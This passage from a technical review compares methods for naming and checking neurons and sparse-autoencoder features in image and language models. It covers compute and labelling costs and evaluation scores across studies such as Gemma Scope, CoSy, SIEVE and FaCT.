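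Filtering explains only part of the lead, because SIEVE still reached 73% without the verification step. Selecting neurons and grouping their images seem to help too. On output units, however, SIEVE did no better than CLIP-Dissect. A user who wants a label for every unit therefore gains less than one might expect from the last column, while a user who prefers no label to a wrong one gains more.

Verification also depends on the image generator. Ji and colleagues repeated the test on a network trained on satellite images, where the generator's pictures looked quite different from real ones. The share of pictures that activated the neurons fell to 75% for SIEVE and 43% for CLIP-Dissect. A low score on such data may mean that the label is wrong, or only that the generator can't produce a realistic satellite image of the concept.

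The paper gives neither a run time nor the number of pictures generated per concept, but verification probably accounts for most of the computing. With two groups per neuron, two concepts per group and ten pictures per concept, each neuron needs 40 pictures. At the two seconds per picture assumed for Describe-and-Dissect, verification would take 80 seconds per neuron, or about 46 hours for 2,048 neurons. A researcher could avoid most of this computing by verifying only the labels they intend to rely on.

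## Sparse autoencoders: features found without labels and named by language models

Methods such as SIEVE have to allow for units that respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, known as the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept corresponds to a combination of units. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) trace the use of sparse autoencoders to this hypothesis in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*.

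Suppose a layer has two units and represents three concepts: "dog" as the activations (1, 0), "tennis" as (0, 1) and "piano" as (0.6, 0.8). The first unit responds to dogs and pianos and the second to tennis and pianos, so neither unit has a good one-word name, although each of the three directions does. Finding these directions from the activations alone is hard because different combinations of concepts can produce the same activations. For example, (0.6, 0.8) fits both "piano" alone and a mix of "dog" at strength 0.6 and "tennis" at strength 0.8. A sparse autoencoder favours "piano" because it uses one concept instead of two. This is sensible if each input contains only a few of the concepts that the network represents.

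### The training objective

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the active features:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\sigma$ sets negative values (in some versions also small positive ones) to zero. Training minimises

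$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty for using many features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the main versions. Early autoencoders used the sum of the feature activations as the penalty. In the example, "piano" would cost $\lambda$ and the mixture of dog and tennis $1.4\lambda$. Gemma Scope's autoencoders instead count the active features. A third design has no penalty and simply keeps the $K$ most active features for each input.

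This objective doesn't refer to human concepts, so training needs no labels and the features, like the clusters that ACE finds, come without names. A person or a model then has to name them. The method therefore uses resources in four steps: storing activations, training the dictionary, describing each feature and scoring the descriptions.

### Storing activations and training the dictionary

Gemma Scope is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 family of language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation vector for every token in every layer. Lieberum and colleagues trained each autoencoder on activation vectors from 4 to 16 billion tokens.

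Storing activation vectors takes a lot of disk space. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, each vector has 2,304 values, or 9,216 bytes at four bytes per value, so the vectors for 8 billion tokens fill about 74 terabytes for a single place in the network. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes in total, or some 22,500 terabytes. They wanted to train several autoencoders on the same data, and they calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the language model again to reproduce them. Someone who knows the right settings in advance could skip the storage and produce the activations during training.

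Training all of Gemma Scope took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and produced more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. The computing total is large because Lieberum and colleagues trained over 2,000 autoencoders, covering every layer of two models at three places per layer, with several levels of sparsity. One autoencoder takes much less. They report 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens for a dictionary of 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours.

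Autoencoders for image classifiers need far less data. De Santis and colleagues trained an autoencoder on vectors from a ResNet-50, one per ImageNet photograph. The 1.3 million vectors would fit into about 11 gigabytes, and training took 5 to 10 hours on one H200 graphics card. Training on about 6,000 bird photographs took 5 to 20 minutes.

Training an autoencoder may also take fewer tokens than Gemma Scope used. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proposes a training method whose selected results for the smallest Gemma 2 model use only 50 million tokens to train the decoder, 80 to 320 times fewer than Gemma Scope. The method also uses 500 million tokens to calculate statistics for rescaling the activations, so the reduction in tokens run through the language model is closer to 8 to 32 times. Such savings are hard to compare because, as Lieberum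 and colleagues point out, researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of autoencoder quality.

### Describing neurons and features

Researchers began using language models to name units on a large scale before most of this work on autoencoders. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 passages of text that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2, along with the activations, and had it write a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the description alone. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The OpenAI group published descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, and called them imperfect.

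*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested these descriptions more strictly. It checked whether a neuron was active on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little causal effect. This may be partly because a neuron that responds to several things has no accurate short description.

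In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, a freely available model, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the saving came from a simpler way of scoring the descriptions. With Claude, writing a million descriptions cost $3,400. Scoring them by predicting activations cost $96,000, which the simpler method reduced to $2,540.

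Running a model locally avoids these fees but takes time. EleutherAI measured 3.14 seconds per description with a compressed version of Llama 3 on a single A6000 graphics card. At that speed, 1.5 million descriptions would take about 55 days.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives an even lower price of $200 per million features. Llama 3.1 writes each feature's description after reading 40 passages of 32 tokens. The $200 figure seems too low, because the paper's own scoring costs imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens, at which the passages alone would cost $435 per million features. A more expensive model would have improved the descriptions little, since Claude's scored only slightly higher than Llama's, and both were about as good as a human's.

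The choice of passages makes more difference. Descriptions based only on a feature's strongest activations are specific but often fail to cover the weaker ones, much like the labels Network Dissection derives from the top 0.5% of activations. Drawing passages from the whole range of activations gives broader descriptions, sometimes too broad. This takes no extra computing, because the number of passages stays the same.

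*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-text descriptions of features with a small formal language. The language can specify an exact string, all forms of a word, or a category such as colours, and can restrict any of these to a context such as politics. For one feature, the ordinary description used over a dozen words to cover "the sequence 54" and the years, times and events it might refer to, while the formal one specified only the string "54". The formal descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that use ordinary language. Generating them cost about $0.0002 per feature with GPT-4o-mini and $0.003 with the larger GPT-4o.

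Shorter descriptions save little money, because most of the price is for reading the examples. But they save time for anyone who has to read thousands of them, and they are more consistent across similar features, which should make duplicates easier to find.

### Scoring costs more than describing

Suppose a feature responds to "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" fits every passage that activates the feature, so testing it only on those passages would not reveal that the description is too broad. Paulo and colleagues therefore include passages that do not activate the feature in their tests.

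In their detection test, a language model reads the description and decides which passages should activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the model decides whether the highlighting is correct. An embedding test needs only a small model that turns the description and the passages into lists of numbers and compares them. Simulation is the test Bills and colleagues used. The table gives the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, and the rank correlation with human ratings.

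| Test | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $50 (separate small model) | – | 0.32 |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | $31,500 to $219,100 | 0.60 |

Fuzzing costs less than simulation and agrees more closely with the human ratings, although people rated only 81 features. At the group's own price, writing 100,000 descriptions costs $20, and fuzzing them costs over 30 times as much. Using fewer passages would reduce the cost proportionally.

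The scores may still be too high. Few random passages contain the word "stop", so even a test with random negative examples will often fail to show that a description is too broad. EleutherAI tried taking negative examples from similar features instead, which makes the test harder.

### The price of 100,000 features in 2026

Suppose a user wants descriptions of 100,000 features and sends 3,000 tokens of examples and instructions for each, getting 50 tokens back. ASCII.jp reported in September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent language model from Anthropic, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The total is

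$$100{,}000\times\left(3{,}000\times\frac{\$2}{10^6}+50\times\frac{\$10}{10^6}\right)=\$600+\$50=\$650.$$

That is about what Oikarinen and colleagues estimated for human labelling of a single unit. Cutting the input to 1,000 tokens, about what EleutherAI used, would reduce the total to $250. Scoring the features by fuzzing would add about $4,200, based on the token counts Paulo and colleagues report.

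Describing all 30 million features in Gemma Scope would cost $195,000 at $650 per 100,000 features, or about $6,000 at the price Boggust and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini. A user with a particular question needs descriptions of only a small share of the features.

### Insect traits: features as pointers to body parts

Biologists want to record insects' physical traits as well as their species, but measuring even simple traits takes an expert minutes per specimen. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, use a sparse autoencoder to find the body parts worth describing. They trained it on DINOv2's activations for insect photographs from BIOSCAN-5M, a large dataset. DINOv2 is an image model that learned without labels. Some of the autoencoder's 24,576 features respond to recognisable body parts, such as one for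 wings and another for antennae.

For each species, the program selects features that occur more often in that species than in its genus, the next larger group. It draws boxes on three photographs of the species around the regions where a feature is active. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a language model that accepts images, then describes what the regions have in common, such as a thin, light brown, segmented leg.

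Training the autoencoder took about 11 hours on H100 graphics cards. Computing the features takes 7.26 milliseconds per image, including 2.74 for DINOv2, while the language model takes 4.62 seconds per description on two H100s. Overall, the pipeline produced 208.9 annotations per hour per card, so the 80,800 in the published dataset took 193 hours on two cards. (The 4.62 seconds alone would allow about 390 per hour per card, so other steps seem to take nearly as long as the language model.)

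Through a paid service, each description would cost $0.0041 with Qwen or $0.0008 with GPT-5 mini. Pahuja and colleagues extrapolate this to $410 and $80 for 100,000 images, which assumes one description per image. Their dataset has 4.2 descriptions per image, which would raise the totals to about $1,700 and $340.

The boxes improved the descriptions. Experts rated them 3.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.15 when Qwen was given similar photographs without boxes. But the experts rated only 30 descriptions per set-up, and all were authors of the paper. Stricter selection of features did not clearly help. It reduced the output for 1,000 images from 7,897 descriptions to 20, and the average rating fell from 3.91 to 3.58.

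The group also used the descriptions to train BioCLIP, an image-text model for biology. Its accuracy at naming species in field photographs rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. Training on the same photographs with only species names gave 39.6%, so nearly all the improvement came from the additional photographs and names.

The autoencoder needs no labels, but the pipeline also compares species, which requires species labels. Only 9.2% of the photographs in BIOSCAN-5M have them. Other collections of plants and animals often have species labels too, so the method could probably be used on them without new annotation.

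### Concept bottlenecks: annotating images for each feature

A concept bottleneck model first predicts which concepts are present in an image, then chooses a class from those predictions alone. A doctor could see, for example, that the model classified a skin lesion as cancer because it detected a certain pattern of pigment. In earlier versions, the concepts came from experts or language models and sometimes included things that aren't visible in a photograph, such as "warm to the touch". De Santis and colleagues instead use a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from an existing classifier.

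Sparse autoencoder features that are almost never active are removed first. GPT-4.1 then names each remaining feature from ten images that activate it and ten that don't, and a program merges features with nearly identical names. For ImageNet, this left 2,648 concepts.

De Santis and colleagues consider each of these names "only a hypothesis", so they also have GPT-4.1 label whether the named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images per concept. Half of these images activate the feature. GPT-4.1 sees the images in grids of 25, alongside a second grid of the feature's strongest examples. A new layer then learns to predict the labels from the classifier's activations. Even if GPT-4.1 misnamed a feature, the new layer should therefore learn the concept that the name refers to.

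Naming a concept costs about $0.02 and annotating it about $0.14, or $424 for all 2,648 ImageNet concepts. At the human review speeds given earlier, people would need 21 to 58 minutes per concept to produce 1,000 labels, or roughly 950 to 2,550 hours in total. The autoencoder also reduces the work by selecting the images. An earlier method that checks every image for every concept would have taken about 300 days of GPU time on ImageNet.

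GPT-4.1's cheap labels contain many errors. On bird photographs, they agreed with human labels 69.5% of the time. Showing the model one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would increase the cost of annotating ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Some disagreements are probably human errors, since a single non-expert chose each label and had to distinguish, for example, a red belly from a reddish-brown one.

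The table shows the share of test images classified correctly when about five concepts account for at least 95% of the evidence for or against a class.

| | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck built from features | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Best earlier bottleneck tested | 69.1% | 64.6% | 62.2% |

High accuracy does not prove that the concepts mean what their names suggest. De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird network's concept names with random ones, such as "bird pizza", and had GPT-4.1 annotate the images again. With ten or more concepts per decision, the random names worked about as well as the real ones, because the last layer can recover much of the original activations from enough predictions, whatever the concepts stand for. The real names did better only with three to five concepts per decision, so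 those results are better evidence that the names are meaningful.

The results also depend heavily on the quality of the helper model. With InternVL3.5, a freely available model, the ImageNet bottleneck had only 1,768 concepts, partly because the model gave many features the same generic names. Accuracy fell to 56.8%.

### Objections to the features

The features an autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary, so no single list is uniquely correct. Suppose a network represents ten colours and ten shapes. A dictionary with 100 entries can have a feature for every combination, such as "red circle", and needs only one active feature per image. A dictionary with 20 entries has to represent colours and shapes separately, so it needs two. Paulo and colleagues saw signs of this in Gemma 2 9B. On text from outside the training collection, about 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000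 were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with 10% in a dictionary of 16,000. They suspect that the larger dictionary learned more features specific to its training data.

Features can also vary between training runs with the same settings, since training starts from random values and several dictionaries may have similar errors. De Santis and colleagues report error margins of at most 0.21 percentage points, but these do not include this variation, because they repeated the later training steps three times with the same annotations and therefore the same features. A published collection such as Gemma Scope at least lets different researchers study the same dictionary. A newly trained dictionary needs new feature descriptions, while human-drawn masks would still be usable.

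Pahuja and colleagues respond to such doubts by using the features to suggest regions and then checking the descriptions. They do not treat the features as the true traits of an insect. This answers the doubts well for their purpose, but less well for somebody who wants a complete list of what a network has learned.

Another objection is that some features have no clear meaning. EleutherAI found one that is active on unrelated function words and punctuation marks. Its effect on the output is much easier to describe, because it makes words like "she" and "her" more likely to come next. A description based only on the passages that activate the feature would leave this out. Paulo and colleagues therefore also describe some features by changing them and reading the text the model produces. On average, features with poor ordinary descriptions were slightly easier to describe this way. Other features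 may be noise, and users can discard those with low scores, but they must first run the description and scoring.

Sparse autoencoders may be unnecessary even when their features are clear. Pahuja and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 which found that autoencoders do not consistently do better than simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* concerns probing, which means detecting a given property of a text from the model's activations. *AxBench* concerns steering, which means changing the activations to influence what the model writes. In both tasks, the researcher already knows which concept to look for. With labelled examples of that concept, a direct method such as TCAV's seems the natural choice, and it avoids the computing needed to train a dictionary.

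Sparse autoencoders are easier to justify when nobody knows which concepts to test. The bottleneck results partly support this, because concepts taken from the classifier gave higher accuracy than lists written in advance. The insect study is less conclusive because it compared the autoencoder with Grad-CAM heat maps only through examples, and did not test whether clustering image patches, a simpler method, would have found the same legs and wings.

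## Checking explanations: crowd ratings, generated images and existing labels

CLIP-Dissect takes about two minutes to name the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, and the user annotates nothing. But it returns a word for every unit whether or not the word fits, so the user still has to check the labels. The user can ask people to rate a label, generate images of what it describes, or, for output units, compare it with the existing class name. Collecting ratings and generating images both take far more resources than producing the label.

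### Why the strongest activations are not enough

In the usual crowd test, people look at the images that most activate a unit and judge whether the unit's description fits them. Bau and colleagues tested Network Dissection this way in 2017, and Oikarinen and Weng did the same for CLIP-Dissect.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives an example of what this test misses. Suppose a unit responds only to pets, and the probing images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

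| Description | Share of active images it fits (recall) | Share of images it fits that are active (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The crowd test measures only recall. Raters would give "animal" the highest score because they never see the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. They also never see images that activate the unit weakly.

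Oikarinen and colleagues therefore had people judge images from the whole range of activations. They scored each label by the correlation between the unit's activations and the presence of the concept,

$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bar a_i\,\bar c_i,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ records whether raters saw the concept there. Both are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect match gives 1, and no relation gives 0.

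### Rating 90 images instead of 50,000

The $600 per description mentioned earlier pays for three ratings of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, at $0.004 per rating. Rating only a small random sample would cost less but would often miss the concept, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 will contain none of them 91% of the time.

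Images with a large product $\bar a_i\bar c_i$ affect the correlation most. Since $\bar c_i$ is unknown until people have rated the image, the program uses an estimate from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, and draws images with large estimated products more often. It corrects for this by giving those images less weight, so an image that was 100 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling counts for a hundredth as much. Poor SigLIP estimates make the result less precise but don't bias it. This technique, called importance sampling, needed about a thirtieth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy.

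The raters are another source of error. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 13% of answers were wrong. If people rated all 50,000 images for a concept present in 50, they would correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the ratings with Bayes' rule. If $y$ of $m$ raters say yes, the probability that the concept is present is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}}{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}+(1-\pi)\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}},$$

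where $\eta=0.13$ is the error rate and $\pi$ is the probability assigned before anyone rated the image. With $\pi=0.01$, two yes votes raise the probability to only 31%. If SigLIP has already put it at 50%, the same two votes raise it to 98%.

Using SigLIP's estimates as $\pi$ cut the number of ratings needed to about a fifth. When $\pi$ was instead set to 0.01 for every image, Bayes' rule did about as well as a simple majority vote. So nearly all of this second saving comes from combining SigLIP's estimates with the human ratings, and nothing corrects for their influence here as it does in the sampling step.

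In the main study, two raters each judged 90 images per description, at a cost of $0.72 per description. The study covered five methods and 100 units in each of two networks, so its 1,000 descriptions took 180,000 ratings and cost $720. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that it would have cost $108,000, 150 times as much, without their two techniques. They expected the estimated correlations to be off by about 12% with SigLIP's estimates and 16% without them. But they measured these errors on only five units with clear concepts such as "lizard", and vaguer labels are probably harder to rate.

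A revised version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations*, appeared in 2026. According to Papernotes' summary, the revised costs are $2,160 instead of about $90,000, roughly a 40-fold reduction. If there are still 1,000 descriptions, the lower cost is $2.16 per description.

### How the methods ranked

The table gives the average correlations from the 2025 version for hidden units of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). "People only" means $\pi$ was the same for every image.

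| Method | ResNet-50, people only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT, people only | ViT, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2024, can describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This study limited it to a single concept, like the other methods. Oikarinen and colleagues say it succeeded because it fits the whole range of activations, while the others focus on the strongest ones.

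Oikarinen and Weng also developed CLIP-Dissect, so the two methods with the highest averages come from the group that ran the study. The tested version of Linear Explanations takes its concept labels from SigLIP, which gives it an advantage when SigLIP also influences the ratings. It still came first for both networks when only people's ratings were used, but by 0.02 to 0.03, and each average has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02. The ranking at the top is therefore less certain than it appears in the columns with SigLIP.

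All the correlations are low. Even at 0.238, the label accounts for under 6% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rating errors lower the correlations somewhat, but a single concept evidently explains little of the behavior of most of these units.

The more elaborate methods did not do better. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models produce overly specific descriptions and fail completely on some units. MAIA's descriptions cost about $65 for 100 units of the ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of the ViT, about as much as having people check them.

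Before paying raters, the group had scored the methods using SigLIP alone. Those scores put the five finalists in the same order as the raters' scores did for the ViT, and in nearly the same order for the ResNet-50. A model may therefore be good enough to rank methods on everyday photographs without human ratings. For mammograms, it would not be safe to rely on either SigLIP or a crowd of non-experts.

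### CoSy: drawing what the description says

*CoSy* uses an image generator instead of raters. The generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws 50 pictures of the described concept. The program runs these pictures through the network along with a control set of ordinary photographs, then compares the unit's responses. One score is the AUC for telling generated pictures from control photographs. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD),

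$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}}-\bar a_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}},$$

where $s_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation over the control photographs. If the generated pictures average 2.5 and the control photographs average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the MAD is 3.

Checking explanations with generated images only works if the network treats those images much like photographs. CoSy tested this on 50 output units in each of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. Activations were slightly higher for generated images than for real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

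The team then scored descriptions of 50 hidden units in each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT did far better than MILAN, whose near-chance results are described above.

| Network and training data | CLIP-Dissect, AUC | INVERT, AUC | CLIP-Dissect, MAD | INVERT, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.96 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
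| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.73 | 4.59 | 2.70 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

INVERT has the higher AUC in four networks, but CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD in five. The CoSy paper acknowledges that AUC favours INVERT, which chooses its labels by that score. Three of INVERT's five authors, Laura Kopf, Marina Höhne and Kirill Bykov, are also among CoSy's six.

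CLIP-Dissect's results are more convincing because its developers had no part in CoSy. INVERT did less well in the crowd study, which was not influenced by its developers or its score.

FALCON got its low scores with its selection step switched off. The team did this because the step leaves only 27 units in three layers of ResNet18, too few for the comparison. When they tested only those 27 units, FALCON still scored below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT.

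Every method scored lower in the earlier layers, probably because the methods mostly returned names of objects for units that respond to simple patterns. The image generator handled abstract descriptions poorly, which may also have lowered the scores.

Drawing 50 pictures for each of three descriptions took 12 minutes on three V100S graphics cards, or 12 minutes of one card's time per description. A layer of 2,048 units, each with a different label, would take nearly six days on the three cards. If a card costs a dollar an hour (a guess), that is about $410, compared with $1,475 for crowd ratings at $0.72 per description. The pictures are also easier to reuse. Pictures generated for "beagle" can be used to test that label on any unit of any network, whereas the images in the crowd study are chosen separately for each unit.

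### Altering the labels on purpose

A score can look reasonable and still fail to detect an obviously bad explanation. To test for this, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* starts with the correct concept for a unit and corrupts the labels that mark which inputs contain it. One test deletes a random half of the labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The other doubles the number of labels by adding wrong ones to random inputs, which makes the concept too broad. A good score should fall in both tests.

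The table shows how often each score fell by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over image and language models. The last column comes from a separate test on units with known concepts. It measures how well each score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Score | Example of use | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
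| Recall | Crowd ratings of top images | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | SIEVE's generated pictures | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC | INVERT, CoSy | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| MAD | CoSy | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Correlation, half the inputs from the strongest | Bills and colleagues | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| IoU | Network Dissection | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | – | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| Correlation | Oikarinen and colleagues | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |

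The paper counts a score as passing if it fell in over 90% of cases in both tests and in simulations with ideal units. Only the last three scores in the table pass. Plain accuracy, which isn't in the table but works like Concept Induction's coverage score, failed both tests.

Rare concepts cause most of the failures. The images wrongly counted as negatives are too small a share of all negatives to lower the AUC much, as with the five dog breeds in the INVERT example.

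CoSy treats every control photograph as a negative, even though some show the described concept. AUC and MAD are little affected by these missing labels, but for the same reason they don't detect when a description is too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, 50 pictures of beagles will activate it more than nearly any control photograph, and "beagle" will get an AUC close to 1.

A crowd test on the strongest images would catch this mistake, since most of those images would show other breeds. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests combining generated images to measure precision with crowd ratings to measure recall. At the prices above, this might cost around a dollar per description. Another option is to have a model look for the concept in every control photograph.

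The correlation results show how much the choice of inputs matters. Bills and colleagues took half of their test passages from those that activate a neuron most, so their test misses many cases where a description fits but the neuron is inactive. This helps explain why a stricter test found so many errors in their highest-scoring descriptions. The 2025 crowd study also samples highly activating inputs more often, but its weights correct for this.

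Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed them too, but adding a constant to all of a unit's activations can change the similarity score considerably without changing which images the unit responds to most.

### Output units: free answers to an easier question

To check a method on output units, the user only has to count how many class names it gets right, without raters or generated images. Most of the methods discussed so far have been tested with some version of this check.

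Success on output units may not carry over to hidden units, which may respond to several unrelated things or to a pattern that nobody has named. CLIP-Dissect named 95% of a ResNet-50's output units correctly, but its labels for hidden units of a ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.15 in the crowd study. These figures measure different things, so the size of the gap means little, but a high score on output units clearly doesn't guarantee good labels for hidden ones. The sound network AST showed a similar mismatch. A poor result can also mislead if the set-up doesn't suit the method, as happened with Network Dissection on ImageNet.

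The checks themselves have also been tested on easy units. The CoSy team showed that their scores separate correct from incorrect names on output units, and Oikarinen and colleagues estimated the error of their check on units with unusually clear concepts. Both checks therefore have the least evidence behind them for hidden units, where people most need them.

### FaCT: consistent features that annotations missed

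Researchers can also check hidden units against existing annotations, but this may mark a good unit as bad. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built image classifiers with a sparse autoencoder inside, so the output depends only on the autoencoder's features. They wanted to know whether each feature responds to the same thing in different images. An older test compares a feature's active regions with human-drawn outlines of object parts.

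Some features responded consistently to things that the annotators had not outlined, such as a ship's mast, or the grass and helmets in sports photographs. Others responded to finer details than the annotations covered, such as the stripe down a dog's face or the windows of a minivan. The older test would wrongly rate all of these features as inconsistent. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues give examples but no count, so it's unclear how many features are affected.

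Their substitute, the C²-score, needs no annotation. It uses DINOv2, the image model from the insect study, to describe every location in an image as a list of numbers. For each image $I$, the program averages these lists over the region where the feature is active, which gives a vector $E(I)$. It then compares the vectors of every pair of images:

$$\text{consistency}=\sum_{I\neq J}S_I\,S_J\cos\bigl(E(I),E(J)\bigr),$$

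where $S_I$ is the feature's share of activation on image $I$. A feature for helmets should give similar vectors whether the helmet is on a cyclist or a footballer.

Finally, the program subtracts the consistency of randomly chosen regions. This matters when comparing features that cover all classes with concepts from methods such as CRAFT, which look within one class. Random regions had a consistency of 0.0005 across all ImageNet classes but 0.40 within a single class, so without this step CRAFT's concepts would score about 0.40 even if they were meaningless.

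In the last block of a ResNet-50, the average C²-score was 0.37 for FaCT's features and 0.09 for the ordinary channels of the same kind of network. The scores agreed fairly well with human judgement. 38 volunteers rated how interpretable the features were, and the rank correlation between each volunteer's ratings and the C²-score was positive for all 38 and above 0.7 for 20.

However, the C²-score doesn't measure whether a feature's name is accurate. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to name six features that affected the choice between "basketball" and "volleyball". They named a feature for limbs "flexible", even though they picked the best of three suggestions. The score also uses only the 5% of images that activate a feature most, so it can't show whether weaker responses fit the same concept, a limit it shares with the usual crowd test.
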